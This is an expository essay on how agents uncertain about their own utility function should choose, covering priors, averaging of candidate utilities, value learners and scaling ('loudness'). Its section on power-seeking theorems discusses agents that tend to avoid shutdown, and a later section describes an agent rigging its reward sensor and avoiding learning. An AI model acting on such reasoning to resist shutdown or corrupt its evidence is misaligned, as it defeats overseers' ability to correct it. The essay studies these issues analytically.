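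But a symmetric prior does not settle which options are worth having. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two powers, illustrated here with four outcomes. An agent can acquire either the power to rule out one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three, or the power to favour one outcome, giving it probability 1/2 and the other three 1/6 each. The agent learns its utility function before it has to use the power.

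| Power | Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.33 |
| Favour one outcome | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Both columns describe symmetric priors, since the agent doesn't know which outcome is the exception. An agent that expects to like almost everything wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that expects to like almost nothing wants a better chance of the one good outcome. No ranking of powers is right for both agents, and an agent can't infer which column describes it from its ignorance about which outcomes are good.

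### An outsider's distribution over agents

The k/(k + 1) calculation resembles a well-known argument that AI systems will tend to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step, R(s) is the reward for s itself, V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and the expectation runs over possible reward functions. With independent uniform rewards, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2. A state from which it can stay put, or move to one other state and stay there, has power 2/3. These are the expected maxima of one and two uniform draws, as in the workshop.

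Their theorems hold for any distribution over reward functions, not just uniform ones. For a given distribution, they consider every way of permuting which states get which rewards. If the options at one state include a relabelled copy of the options at another, then at least as many permutations give the first state more power than the second as give it less. They prove a similar result about which actions are optimal, and conclude that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument from optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures.

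The distribution in these theorems represents the beliefs of an outsider predicting what an agent will do, while the agent knows its own reward function. Suppose many such agents must choose between shutdown and a branch with k other final outcomes, and that each agent's utilities are independent uniform draws. Shutdown is the best of the k + 1 outcomes for one agent in k + 1, so the outsider should expect a fraction k/(k + 1) of them to take the branch, or three quarters when k = 3. An agent that does not yet know its own utility function but expects to learn it has an expected utility of 3/4 from the branch and 1/2 from shutdown, so it always takes the branch. The fraction is the same in both calculations, but it is the probability of a choice for the outsider and an expected utility for the uncertain agent. Choice probability and expected utility can also favour different actions. Turner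 and colleagues give an environment in which moving towards states of greater power is suboptimal for most reward functions, because power depends on the mean over reward functions and a count of optimal actions does not.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting permutations at all. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was not close to having those values swapped. Likewise, training might make some reward functions far more likely than their permutations, so knowing what most permutations favour is little help in predicting how a real agent will behave. This is a serious objection to the outsider's forecast, but it has less force when the agent itself has a symmetric prior, because that agent gives weight to the permuted candidates when it chooses. The question for such an agent is whether its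 prior is reasonable.

Another of Thorstad's objections applies to both cases. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is large enough, counting states now favours entering it. Either giving agents a Dreamland can prevent power-seeking, or sensible agents will notice that its states are much alike and value them similarly, in which case counting states was never a good guide. The uncertain agent in the workshop faces the same problem. A choice among ten Dreamland states with independent utilities is worth 10/11 to it, more than the 3/4 it gets from three products. If it knows that all ten have the same utility, the choice is worth 1/2. To avoid preferring an option just because it contains more outcomes, the agent needs a prior under which similar outcomes tend to have similar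 utilities, and that requires an opinion about which outcomes are similar.

Random goals can also favour things other than power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their desires. More plans begin with an early action that allows more choices later, which favours it, but the action also makes the future less predictable, which counts against it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow has no idea which bias is stronger in a particular case, and asks anyone who objects to the random desires to say what distribution they would use instead.

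### Simplicity priors

One such prior favours utility functions with short descriptions. It gives a utility function whose description is ℓ bits long the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. There are 2^ℓ strings of length ℓ. If every string described a utility function, the weights at each length would sum to 1, so the total over all lengths would be infinite and the prior would be improper. The standard remedy is a code in which no description is the beginning of another. If one tosses a coin for each bit and stops as soon as the bits spell a complete description, the chance of producing a particular ℓ-bit description is 2^−ℓ. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their chances total at most 1, and the prior is proper however many utility functions it covers.

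*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a prior of this type for inferring the preferences of a physical object. Agents are patterns of cells in a grid world, and Bayes' rule gives each pattern a posterior over utility functions. A utility function has a high likelihood if a rational designer trying to maximise it would probably have chosen that pattern. The prior keeps contrived functions from getting the highest posterior just because they fit the pattern perfectly. It also gives zero weight to uncomputable functions, which leaves countably many candidates, so the sum over them is well defined.

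A simplicity prior is less sensitive to splitting than a symmetric one. A utility function that ignores the metal in a paperclip usually has a shorter description than one that depends on it, so it keeps more weight when the agent starts to distinguish steel from brass. But the weights depend on the language used for the descriptions. Suppose the only candidates are "maximise clips", which takes 3 bits, and "maximise staples", which takes 6. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/64, which scale to 8/9 and 1/9. With the workshop's figures, making only clips then scores 0.89 and making a mixture scores 0.6, so the agent makes only clips. In a language where the two lengths are swapped, it makes only staples.

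Translating between two languages takes a program of some fixed length, say c bits, so changing the language changes any weight by a factor of at most about 2^c. This limit often reassures scientists, because enough data can outweigh a constant factor. It doesn't help an agent that has to act before it has that data, since with c = 20 the factor could be as large as about a million.

A proper simplicity prior also does not guarantee finite expected utilities. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so a candidate utility function that assigns such a number to a single staple can dominate the sum. Oesterheld suggests restricting utilities to an interval such as [0, 1], which prevents this.

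A simplicity prior should not be treated as total ignorance, mainly because it strongly favours goals with short descriptions. If what people value takes 1,000 more bits to describe than maximising paperclips, the prior gives it a weight smaller by a factor of 2^1000. Favouring simplicity may be sensible for laws of physics, where simple hypotheses have done well, but there is no comparable record for hypotheses about what an agent ought to want.

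### Maximum entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and for a list of candidates with probabilities p it equals −Σ p log p. Under the principle of maximum entropy, a reasoner adopts the distribution with the highest entropy that fits what it knows. If it knows only a finite list of candidates, it gives them equal weights. If it knows only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, it uses the independent uniform draws described above, which Turner and colleagues call the maximum-entropy distribution.

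For a continuous quantity, the result depends on what one measures. Suppose a paperclip is worth 1, and the agent knows only that a staple is worth somewhere between half a clip and two clips. If it measures the value of a staple in clips, the maximum-entropy prior is flat from 1/2 to 2. There is then a 2/3 probability that a staple is worth more than a clip, and a staple is worth 1.25 clips on average. If it instead measures how many staples a clip is worth, that number also lies between 1/2 and 2. But a flat prior on it gives only a 1/3 probability that a staple is worth more than a clip, and a staple is worth about 0.92 clips on average. One agent prefers the staple and the other prefers the clip, though they started with the same information. (Some theorists would have the agent keep both priors, which calls for a different rule of choice.)

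Alignment researchers have argued online about whether to apply the principle to the goals that trained AI systems will pursue in unfamiliar situations. Its defenders regard it as a starting point for someone who knows nothing else, to be revised as they learn more. Critics reply that it leads to confident predictions that look absurd. Most utility functions over states of the universe have their maximum at one of the vast number of states that consist of diffuse hydrogen and radiation. Someone who had never met a human and applied the principle to humans would have predicted, wrongly, that they do not want to survive. The critics add that neural networks could not generalise at all if they treated every hypothesis alike.

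Requiring the goal to match behaviour in training does not solve the problem. If utilities are independent, the utility of one outcome provides no information about any other, so the goal remains random for outcomes that training did not cover. An agent with this prior over its own utility function would have to learn about each outcome separately. Turner and colleagues concede part of the critics' case, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is prior information. As a description of ignorance, the maximum-entropy prior at least makes clear what it leaves out, but the critics are right that anyone who knows how a goal arose should not use this prior to predict it.

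### Weights taken from people

Recent work on machine ethics mostly avoids the problem by starting from opinions that people already hold. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) sets the initial weight of an ethical theory to the share of people who endorse it. These weights naturally sum to 1. If someone divides a theory into two versions, its supporters divide too, so the two versions together keep the original's weight. Giving every theory on the list equal weight would instead give the two versions more influence together than the original had.

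Surveys usually cover simplified cases, so Szabo and Modgil adjust the weights to the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a hospital during a military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a scarce supply of insulin. Utilitarianism, on which the best action has the best consequences for everyone's well-being, starts with a weight of 0.6. Deontology, on which an action's rightness depends on rules, starts with 0.4. Because the robot has little time or computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, they multiply the utilitarian weight for saving the insulin by 0.1. The weights for that option become 0.06 and 0.4, or about 0.13 and 0.87 when rescaled to sum to 1. The weights for saving the patient stay at 0.6 and 0.4, because the robot can predict the result.

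Using different weights for different actions can lead the robot to choose an action that every theory ranks below another. In another version of the example, two forms of utilitarianism both favour the left room, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the left room scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. With weights of 0.13 and 0.87, the right room scores 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot goes right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to put one action above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses in the combined figures because the groups have different weights. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, because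 more of them applied to departments with low admission rates.

The comparison explains the arithmetic but does not justify the choice. If the robot cannot tell whether the insulin will be needed, that doubt belongs in its estimate of what going left will achieve, E[u | a]. It is not a reason to think utilitarianism is less likely to be right. Each theory then has the same weight for both rooms, so an action that scores higher under every theory always gets the higher total.

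## Acting on the average of the candidate utility functions

An agent that keeps the same weights for every action can rank its actions in two ways. It can compute an action's expected utility under each candidate and average the results, as V(a) does, or it can average the candidates into a single function and then take the expected value of that function. Under mild conditions the two procedures agree, so an agent that is unsure what it values behaves as if it had one settled utility function.

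### Exchanging the two averages

Suppose there are finitely many candidates and outcomes, and the probability P(o | a) that action a leads to outcome o does not depend on which candidate is right. The proof has four steps.

1. Write out the expected utility in V(a) as a sum over outcomes: V(a) = Σᵤ P(u) Σₒ P(o | a) u(o).
2. Multiply every term of the inner sum by P(u): V(a) = Σᵤ Σₒ P(u) P(o | a) u(o).
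3. Add the same terms in the other order. P(o | a) is the same for every candidate, so it comes out of the inner sum: V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) Σᵤ P(u) u(o).
4. Call the inner sum ū(o). Then V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) ū(o), which is the expected value of ū under action a.

The agent ranks gambles by the expected value of ū, the average utility function, so ū is a utility function like any other. If no further evidence is coming, the agent makes the same choices as one that is certain of ū.

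In the workshop, suppose candidate 1 counts only clips and candidate 2 counts only staples, each as a share of what the workshop could make if it made nothing else. With probability q on candidate 1, the average utility function ū is q × clips + (1 − q) × staples. The agent is certain that only one product matters, but it acts as though both did. So ū need not be one of the candidates, and the agent may even be sure that ū is not the right function.

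The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) show that an agent that knows its utility function and is unsure only about the state of the world can forget its observations once it has computed its posterior. An agent that is unsure only about its utility function can forget the posterior too and keep only the average utility function ū, which is one number per outcome.

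An agent that may receive more evidence should not replace its candidate utility functions with their average, ū. Suppose one agent gives a weight of one half to each of two candidates, one valuing only clips and the other only staples, while a second agent is certain that clips and staples matter equally. Both agents have the same ū, so they make the same choices at first. If the owner then announces that only staples matter, the first agent changes its behaviour, but the second has no reason to.

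### When the order of averaging matters

With infinitely many candidates or outcomes, the third step needs Fubini's theorem, which says when one may exchange the order of two integrals. It has three conditions:

- Both weightings are σ-finite, meaning that each divides into countably many pieces of finite weight. Probability distributions always meet this condition.
- The number u(o) is a measurable function of u and o together, which roughly means that it varies regularly enough to integrate.
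- The double integral of the absolute value |u(o)|, over candidates and outcomes, is finite.

The third condition is the one most likely to fail. The flat prior on the plane is σ-finite, but the absolute utilities integrate to infinity under it, and ū does not exist. With a proper prior, the condition holds if every candidate utility function takes values between the same bounds −B and B, because the double integral is then at most B.

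Even if each candidate is bounded, the order of averaging can change the result. Number the candidates and the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give candidate n a weight of 1/2ⁿ. Suppose an action leads to outcome n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and candidate n assigns 4ⁿ to outcome n, −2 × 4ⁿ to outcome n + 1, and 0 to everything else. The action's expected utility under candidate n is 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ = 0, so averaging over outcomes first gives V(a) = 0. If we average over candidates first, outcome 1 gets a contribution only from candidate 1, so its average utility is 4 × 1/2 = 2. Every later outcome gets two contributions that cancel, so the expected value of ū is 2 × 1/2 = 1. If another action were worth 0.5 under every candidate, which action ranked higher would depend on the order of averaging.

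An unbounded utility function can cause trouble even for an agent that is certain of its values. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proves that every policy has an undefined expected utility if the agent's utility function is unbounded and its hypotheses about its environment include every computable function. One of the proof's assumptions is perhaps not plausible, but the result is another reason to bound every candidate utility function, as Oesterheld suggests.

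### Candidates that dislike risk

The proof also assumes that each candidate values a gamble at the expected utility of its outcome. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) drops this assumption. It allows candidate "valuations" that penalise a gamble for uncertainty about how good its outcome will be, so an even chance of 4 or 0 may be worth 1 instead of 2.

In their example, an agent divides its confidence equally between two such valuations. The first option guarantees an outcome worth 4 on one valuation and 0 on the other. The second is a fair coin toss between an outcome worth 4 on both valuations and one worth 0 on both. If the agent values each option under each valuation and then averages, the first option scores 2 and the second scores 1. If it averages the valuations outcome by outcome and then takes the expectation, both score 2. If it applies the valuations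 to its overall chance of getting 4 or 0, whatever the source of the uncertainty, both score 1. A fourth procedure penalises only uncertainty about values, which gives the first option 1 and the second 2.

Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all such procedures agree exactly when the agent gives no weight to valuations that depart from expected value. Candidate utility functions meet this condition by definition. A utility function can still express caution about clips or money by assigning less utility to each additional unit, but it has no separate penalty for risk in utility itself. An agent that thinks such a penalty might be right must choose a procedure before it can talk about "the average". Dietrich and Jabarian suspect that few people, if any, are certain enough to avoid that choice.

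### The workshop's thresholds

With probability q on candidate 1, making only clips scores q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q. Making only staples scores 1 − q, and making a mixture scores 0.6q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6. The agent therefore makes clips when q is above 0.6, staples when q is below 0.4, and the mixture in between. At exactly 0.4 or 0.6, two actions tie. (Multiplying one candidate's numbers by a constant would move these thresholds.)

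An agent could instead pick the most probable candidate and maximise that function alone. The table compares the two rules.

| q | Clips | Staples | Mixture | Best on average | Best for the most probable candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Staples | Staples |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Mixture | Staples |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Mixture | Clips |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Clips | Clips |

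At q = 0.55, candidate 1 is more probable and ranks clips first. But making only clips has a 0.45 probability of producing nothing of value, while the mixture is worth 0.6 whichever candidate is right. Acting on the most probable candidate ignores how probable the other candidate is and how much value would be lost if that one were right.

That rule also depends on how finely the agent divides its candidates. Suppose it splits candidate 1 into two versions, one that assigns slightly more value to steel clips and one that assigns slightly more to brass clips, each with a probability of 0.275. Candidate 2, at 0.45, is now the most probable, so the agent switches from clips to staples, although it is as confident as before that clips are what matters. The average utility function hardly changes, because the two versions assign almost the same values to the workshop's products and their probabilities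 still add up to 0.55.

### Same evidence, different actions

Suppose three agents run identical workshops and see the same evidence, which is twice as likely if candidate 1 is right as if candidate 2 is. Their prior probabilities for candidate 1 were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Bayes' rule raises these to about 0.67, 0.46 and 0.33. The first agent now makes clips, the second makes the mixture and the third makes staples.

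Each agent maximizes expected utility given its prior, and none has misread the evidence or miscalculated. Anyone who thinks that one of them is acting wrongly therefore has to object to that agent's prior. Since ignorance does not single out a prior, the objection must rest on something else, such as knowledge of who built the workshop and why.

### Actions that some prior can make best

Some actions cannot be defended by any choice of prior. With finitely many candidates and actions, an action is best or tied for best under some prior exactly when no way of randomizing among the available actions has higher expected utility under every candidate.

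One half of the proof starts with a random choice that does better than the original action under every candidate utility function. That choice has a higher average utility under every prior. Its average is a weighted mean of the averages of the actions it might select, so for each prior, at least one of those actions must have a higher average than the original.

To prove the other half, we can plot each action as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities under the candidates. Choosing randomly among the actions gives the points in the region between them. If nothing in that region beats a given action on every coordinate, a straight boundary (a line for two candidates, a plane for three) separates the region from the set of points that would beat it. The slope of the boundary gives non-negative weights under which no available action scores higher than the given action. Scaling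 these weights to sum to 1 gives the prior.

Suppose the workshop's machines were worse and the mixture scored only 0.45 under each candidate. Neither clips nor staples would beat it under both candidates, but tossing a coin to choose between them would, with an expected score of 0.5 under each. No prior could then make the mixture best. With a score of 0.6, the mixture passes the test, even though neither candidate ranks it first.

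The test becomes very weak when the agent considers more candidates. If every utility function is a candidate, then for any outcome the agent can guarantee, some prior makes guaranteeing it the best action. The averaging rule then excludes very little, and the agent's choice depends almost entirely on the prior.

### When the right candidate depends on the facts

When an action's effects depend on which candidate is right, as in Houlding's cake shop, the agent can still average the candidates first, but it has to average over whole histories. A history h describes everything that happens, including what the agent does. Assuming that the agent's choice of action is not itself evidence about the candidates, Bayes' rule gives

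Σᵤ P(u) Σₕ P(h | u, a) u(h) = Σₕ P(h | a) Σᵤ P(u | h) u(h).

The inner sum on the right is the average utility of the history, using each candidate's weight conditional on that history instead of its prior weight.

Suppose the workshop's owner knows which product matters and orders the wire that suits it nine times in ten. The machines have an automatic setting that makes whichever product suits the wire. An agent with q = 0.5 must choose a setting before it sees the delivery. The automatic setting has an expected utility of 0.9 under either candidate. If the agent averaged outcome by outcome with its prior weights, clips and staples would each be worth 0.5, so the automatic setting would score 0.5. The agent would then wrongly choose the mixture, which scores 0.6. Averaging over histories avoids this mistake. After a delivery of clip wire, candidate 1 has a probability of 0.9, so a history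 with clip wire and clips is worth 0.9. A history with staple wire and clips is worth only 0.1, although the product is the same.

Armstrong gives a more extreme case with a deliberately absurd agent. It thinks the right goal is equally likely to be baking cakes or causing deaths. It can produce three of whichever is easier or one of the other, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. If the right goal is independent of which is easier, the agent produces three of the easier one, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it learns from a reliable source that the right goal is always the harder one, it produces one of that, for an expected utility of 1. Its weights on cakes and deaths are one half each in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the right goal is correlated with which one is easier.

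Even a complete history may not determine which candidate is right. Armstrong points out that the weights may stay strictly between 0 and 1 even for an agent that has gathered all the morally relevant information. Such an agent would permanently act on an average of the candidates.

### Dewey's value learner

The average over histories is the core of the agent that Dewey proposed in 2011. Its histories are interaction histories, sequences of the agent's own actions and observations. In the notation used here, the agent chooses the next action y that maximises

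Σₕ P(h | past, y) Σᵤ P(u | h) u(h),

where h runs over the complete interaction histories that could follow from the past, and P(h | past, y) is the probability that h comes about if the agent does y next. The inner sum is the average utility function, and the outer sum takes its expected value. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent judges each possible future by the weights on the utility functions that would hold if that future came about, not by the weights it has now.

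The inner sum depends only on h, so it is a single fixed function of histories. A value learner therefore makes the same choices as an agent that was certain of this function from the start, even though the value learner expects to learn. The function may look odd to someone who thinks utility depends only on the product, because it can give a box of staples high utility in histories where the owner asked for staples and low utility in histories where she asked for clips.

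Dewey says that value learners can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, as long as the designers specify what counts as evidence about it. They do this by choosing P(u | h), which the formula does not determine. Two designers who agree on the candidate utility functions but choose different rules for P(u | h) will build agents with different average utility functions.

Armstrong's formula averages the candidates within each possible world, and he criticizes Dewey for not distinguishing between worlds that look the same to the agent. If a crate of clips reaches the customer in one world and sinks at sea in another, and the agent never finds out which, both worlds have the same interaction history, so Dewey's formula gives them the same utility. The designer can fix this by defining u(h), for each candidate u, as the expected u-value of the worlds compatible with the history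 h, calculated on the assumption that u is right. The two formulas then rank actions the same way, and the candidates can give weight to things that the agent never observes.

### Everitt and Hutter's version

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent that takes one action a, reaches a state s and observes a reward r. The value of the action is

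V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s),

summed over states, rewards and candidates. B holds the agent's beliefs about states and rewards, and C holds its beliefs about the utility functions. As in Dewey's formula, the agent averages the candidates with the weights they will have after the evidence. Everitt and Hutter also assume that the state alone is no evidence about which candidate is right, which rules out cases like the owner's choice of wire. They keep the sums well defined by allowing only finitely or countably many states, candidates and rewards, with bounded rewards.

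Without a further restriction, the agent can gain by corrupting its evidence. In the chess example, it can either lose or reach a neutral position, which both candidate utility functions value at 0. The true utility function assigns −1 to losing and has a weight of 2/3, while the other assigns 1 to losing and has a weight of 1/3. If the agent loses and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, only the second function fits the report. Its weight rises to 1, so the formula assigns losing a value of 1.

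Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only actions after which the rewards that B predicts are as probable as C implies. Rigging the sensor fails this test, because B then predicts a reward of 1 with certainty while C gives it a probability of only 1/3. For the actions that pass, the expected weight of each candidate after the evidence equals its prior weight, and the formula reduces to

V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) Σᵤ C(u) u(s).

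The inner sum is now the average utility function under the prior. Losing scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The prior average is enough because the agent acts only once in this model, and the evidence arrives too late to affect that action.

An agent that takes several actions could recompute the average after each observation and maximise the latest version. Everitt and Hutter reject this design because the agent would have a different utility function at each step and would try to avoid learning so that its later choices served its present utility function. Armstrong shows the same mistake with the cake-or-death agent, which this time can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Under its present weights of one half each, asking which goal is right is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it does not ask. Under the weights it will have after each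 answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

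## How the scale of each candidate changes the choice

The scale of a candidate's numbers is a convention, but it affects the average and so can change the agent's choice. With q = 0.5, the agent in the workshop makes the mixture, which scores 0.6 against 0.5 for making only clips. Doubling all of candidate 1's numbers, so that it assigns 2 to making only clips, 0 to making only staples and 1.2 to the mixture, doesn't change the preferences it expresses. But making only clips now scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 and the mixture scores 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the agent makes only clips.

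Adding a constant to a candidate's utilities does not change the choice. If candidate 1's numbers all rise by 100, every action's expected utility rises by 50 and the ranking stays the same. *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* notes that only the scaling causes a problem.

A large enough scale can outweigh any small probability. If someone multiplies candidate 1's numbers by k, making only clips beats the mixture whenever kq > 1.5(1 − q). At q = 0.01, a factor of 150 is enough. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) warns of designers who measure one moral theory in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", which inflates the second theory's numbers a million times. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) use "fanaticism" for cases where a theory dominates an agent's behaviour even though the agent has little confidence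 in it.

This can happen without any mistake about units. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of their happiness, and average utilitarianism ranks them by happiness per person. If everyone starts with one unit of happiness, and a unit counts equally in both theories, the policy gains 6 billion units on the total view and loses half a unit on the average view. An agent that weights the two theories by their probabilities adopts the policy unless its probability for the total view is below about one in 12 billion.

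### From scale to loudness

Fallenstein and Stiennon show that a candidate's probability and scale affect the agent's choices only through their product. For each candidate u, let scale(u) be the difference between its highest and lowest values. Let norm(u) be u minus its lowest value, divided by scale(u), so that it runs from 0 to 1. The derivation has four steps.

1. Write each candidate as u = scale(u) × norm(u) + min(u), where min(u) is its lowest number.
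2. Substitute this into the agent's score for an action: V(a) = Σ P(u) scale(u) E[norm(u) | a] + Σ P(u) min(u).
3. Drop the second sum. It is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the ranking.
4. Divide what remains by S = Σ P(u) scale(u). This is a positive constant as long as some candidate with positive probability is not indifferent between all outcomes.

The agent therefore ranks actions by Σ L(u) E[norm(u) | a], where

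L(u) = P(u) scale(u) / S.

L(u) is the candidate's loudness, and the loudnesses sum to 1. After the doubling, the products of probability and scale are 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the loudnesses are 2/3 and 1/3. Clips score 2/3, the mixture 0.6 and staples 1/3, the same ranking as before. The workshop's thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 apply to candidate 1's loudness, which equals q only when the two scales are equal.

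Many combinations of probability and scale give the same loudness. If candidate 2 has a scale of 1, candidate 1 has a loudness of 2/3 when its probability is 0.5 and its scale is 2, when they are 0.2 and 8, or when they are 0.8 and 0.5. Agents with these three combinations make the same choices among the workshop's products. Fallenstein and Stiennon conclude that designers who must pick both a prior and a set of scales specify more than the agent's decisions require. Designers could pick the loudnesses directly, which takes only as many numbers as the prior alone.

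### Why loudness is not a degree of belief

Loudnesses are positive and sum to 1, but treating them as probabilities leads to bad predictions. Suppose again that the owner knows which product matters and orders the right wire nine times in ten. With q = 0.5, clip wire should arrive half the time. An agent that treated the loudnesses of 2/3 and 1/3 as its beliefs would expect clip wire with probability 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.63, and would find that it arrives less often than predicted. The rescaling does preserve the owner's nine-in-ten accuracy, because it multiplies the probability of every world in which a given candidate is right by the same factor.

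Loudness also depends on how one normalises the candidates. Suppose we add to the list of outcomes a chrome-plated clip that the workshop cannot make. The doubled candidate 1 assigns it 4, and candidate 2 assigns it 0. Candidate 1's range is now 4, so its loudness rises from 2/3 to 4/5, although nobody has learned anything about which candidate is right. Clips, the mixture and staples now score 0.4, 0.36 and 0.2, which are 0.6 times their previous scores, so the agent's choice is the same.

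Fallenstein and Stiennon consider the objection that designers should use their intuitions about probabilities. They agree that designers have these intuitions, but doubt that people have similar ones about how strong one morality's preferences are compared with another's. The doubt is greater when a machine has to learn what another agent wants, because that agent's utility function only summarizes its choices, and nothing makes its preferences "twice as strong" under one hypothesis as under another. This is a good reason to think that the scales are partly arbitrary, but a weaker reason to merge them with the probabilities, since a designer who specifies only the combined quantity, loudness, can no longer check the probabilities against evidence.

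### Probability and utility in an agent's choices

Someone who watched the agent make clips could not tell whether it did so because the candidate favoring clips was probable or because that candidate had a large scale. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker found a similar ambiguity in agents that have only one utility function. In Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent ranks propositions, including propositions about its own actions. The value of a proposition is the average utility of the states in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities.

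If three equally likely states have utilities 0, 1 and 2, the proposition that the state is either the worst or the best has a value of 1, the same as the middle state. If the probabilities are instead 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 and the utilities are 0, 1 and 4/3, the value of "worst or best" is (1/6 × 0 + 1/2 × 4/3) / (2/3), which is still 1, the same as the middle state. The other comparisons between propositions also stay the same, so we cannot tell from the agent's preferences which set of numbers is right.

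The general method multiplies the probability of each state by cU + d, where U is the state's utility, and replaces the utility with (aU + b)/(cU + d). The constants must satisfy ad > bc, and cU + d must be positive in every state and have an average of 1. The value of every proposition then changes from V to (aV + b)/(cV + d), which increases with V, so the propositions stay in the same order. The example uses a = 1, b = 0 and c = d = 1/2.

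Alignment researchers call this change Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, and some at MIRI use "probutility" for the combination of probability and utility that it leaves unchanged. One of their examples is an agent that seems to ignore all evidence that love is not real. It may think a loveless world is extremely improbable, or it may not care what happens in such a world, and its choices would be the same either way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem avoids this ambiguity because its gambles come with stated probabilities that the agent accepts. A machine that watches people act doesn't know what probabilities they accept, so it needs some assumption or evidence beyond their choices to separate what they believe from what they want.

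### What has to be finite

Loudness also gives a more exact version of the claim about improper priors. Fallenstein and Stiennon checked only finite cases with a proper prior, so this version is derived from their result but not stated by them. Let w(u) be the weight of each candidate u on an infinite list, where the weights need not have a finite total. Two actions can differ in expected utility under u by at most scale(u), so each candidate adds at most w(u) × scale(u) to the comparison. If these products have a finite total, every pair of actions has a definite expected difference, and the order in which the candidates are summed does not matter.

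An improper prior can pass this test. Suppose each candidate has a weight of 1 and the scales are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The weights sum to infinity, but the products of weight and scale sum to 1. If clips score higher than staples by the full scale under odd-numbered candidates, and lower by the full scale under even-numbered ones, the expected difference is 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/8 − …, or 1/3, and the agent prefers clips. It makes the same choices as an agent with a proper prior of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on over candidates that all have a scale of 1.

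Even under a proper prior, the expected difference between two outcomes can be undefined. If the candidates have those weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and scales of 2, 4, 8 and so on, every product of weight and scale is 1. The expected difference between clips and staples is then 1 − 1 + 1 − …, which has no definite sum. The agent may still be able to rank other pairs, such as two actions that differ under only a few candidates. But with finitely many outcomes, if the products add up to infinity, at least one pair of outcomes must have an infinite or undefined expected difference. This is because each candidate's highest and lowest numbers fall on some pair, and with only finitely many pairs, at least one must account for an infinite part of the total.

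With an improper prior, the total across candidates is finite only if their scales shrink quickly. A few candidates then have nearly all the influence on the agent's choices, as if it had given them most of the probability. No set of scales gives infinitely many candidates equal influence.

The theorem by de Blanc on unbounded utility, where the agent is unsure only about the world, depends on the same products of weight and scale. The agent acts and perceives in turn, and its environment is a rule that determines each perception from the agent's actions so far. The theorem assumes that:

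- every rule that a computer program can follow has a positive probability;
- a program can compute a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities;
- utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions, and a program can find beginnings of sequences that guarantee a utility above any given number.

The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit in the same computable sense, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

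The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs produces when run on the input 0. B exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n. For each n, there is an environment that fits everything the agent has seen and then supplies perceptions worth at least B(n), whatever the agent does. The probability of this environment is at least 1/f(n), where f is a computable function. Since B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n, the product of probability and utility is at least 1 infinitely often, so the sum of these products cannot converge.

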